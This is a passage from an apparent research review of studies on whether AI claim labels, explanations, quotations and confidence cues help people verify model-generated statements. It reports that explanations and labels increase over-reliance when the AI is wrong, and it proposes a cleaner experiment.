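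*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of claim labels. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate, and labelled both the claims and the sentence. Different groups, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none.

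The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences.

| What people saw | People's accuracy when the assistant was right | People's accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
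| Search results, quotations, reasoning and labels | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The displays with labels helped people most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the displays did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The only display that did showed search results and quotations. It helped people when the assistant was right and left them no worse off when it was wrong, which is the pattern appropriate reliance should produce.

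These results may understate how useful labels are in ordinary use, because the assistant was wrong on about two in five of the selected sentences. Jain and colleagues report that some other displays did better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. People working without help also improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set in a later round. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full display with labels and confidence lowered accuracy.

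The study doesn't isolate the effect of the claim labels. Participants who saw them also saw the label for the whole sentence, which they could copy, and a written explanation of each claim's accuracy, which would usually reveal the claim's label. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same claims, quotations and whole-sentence label, but show the claim labels to only half the participants.

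Persuasive explanations were also a risk in other studies. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had made about 30% of these facts wrong. People received the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time. People were about as accurate with the paragraphs as with the full article, but they caught fewer errors with the explanation.

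This is partly because the prompt told the model to justify the answer whether or not it was correct, so claim labels from a neutral judge might do less harm. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, the ones people would most want to split into claims.

An earlier comparison of explanations and retrieved passages, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that people relied too much on wrong explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment included in Sun's thesis, people could open the underlying evidence while judging a claim and an AI system's verdict on it. They used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient, which is sensible but depends on their noticing the problem.

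Marking doubtful parts of an answer may work better than explaining it. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researching products with an AI search tool made more accurate decisions when colors showed how confident the model was. They were much more likely to look for further information when the color indicated low confidence. Like claim labels, these colors direct attention to particular statements, but they show the model's confidence instead of how a statement relates to a source. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested scores for individual words and phrases, which are even closer to claim labels. It measured how much people trusted the answers and how easy they found them to check, but not how many errors they caught.

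None of these studies tests whether claim labels help people predict what a model will do, which is the outcome most relevant to explanation. A researcher could show one group the lawn mower pair with only its verdict and another group the same pair with its claim labels. Both groups would predict the model's verdict on "two people cut grass by hand". The test would need pairs that the model gets wrong, because people could predict its correct verdicts just by working out the right answers themselves.
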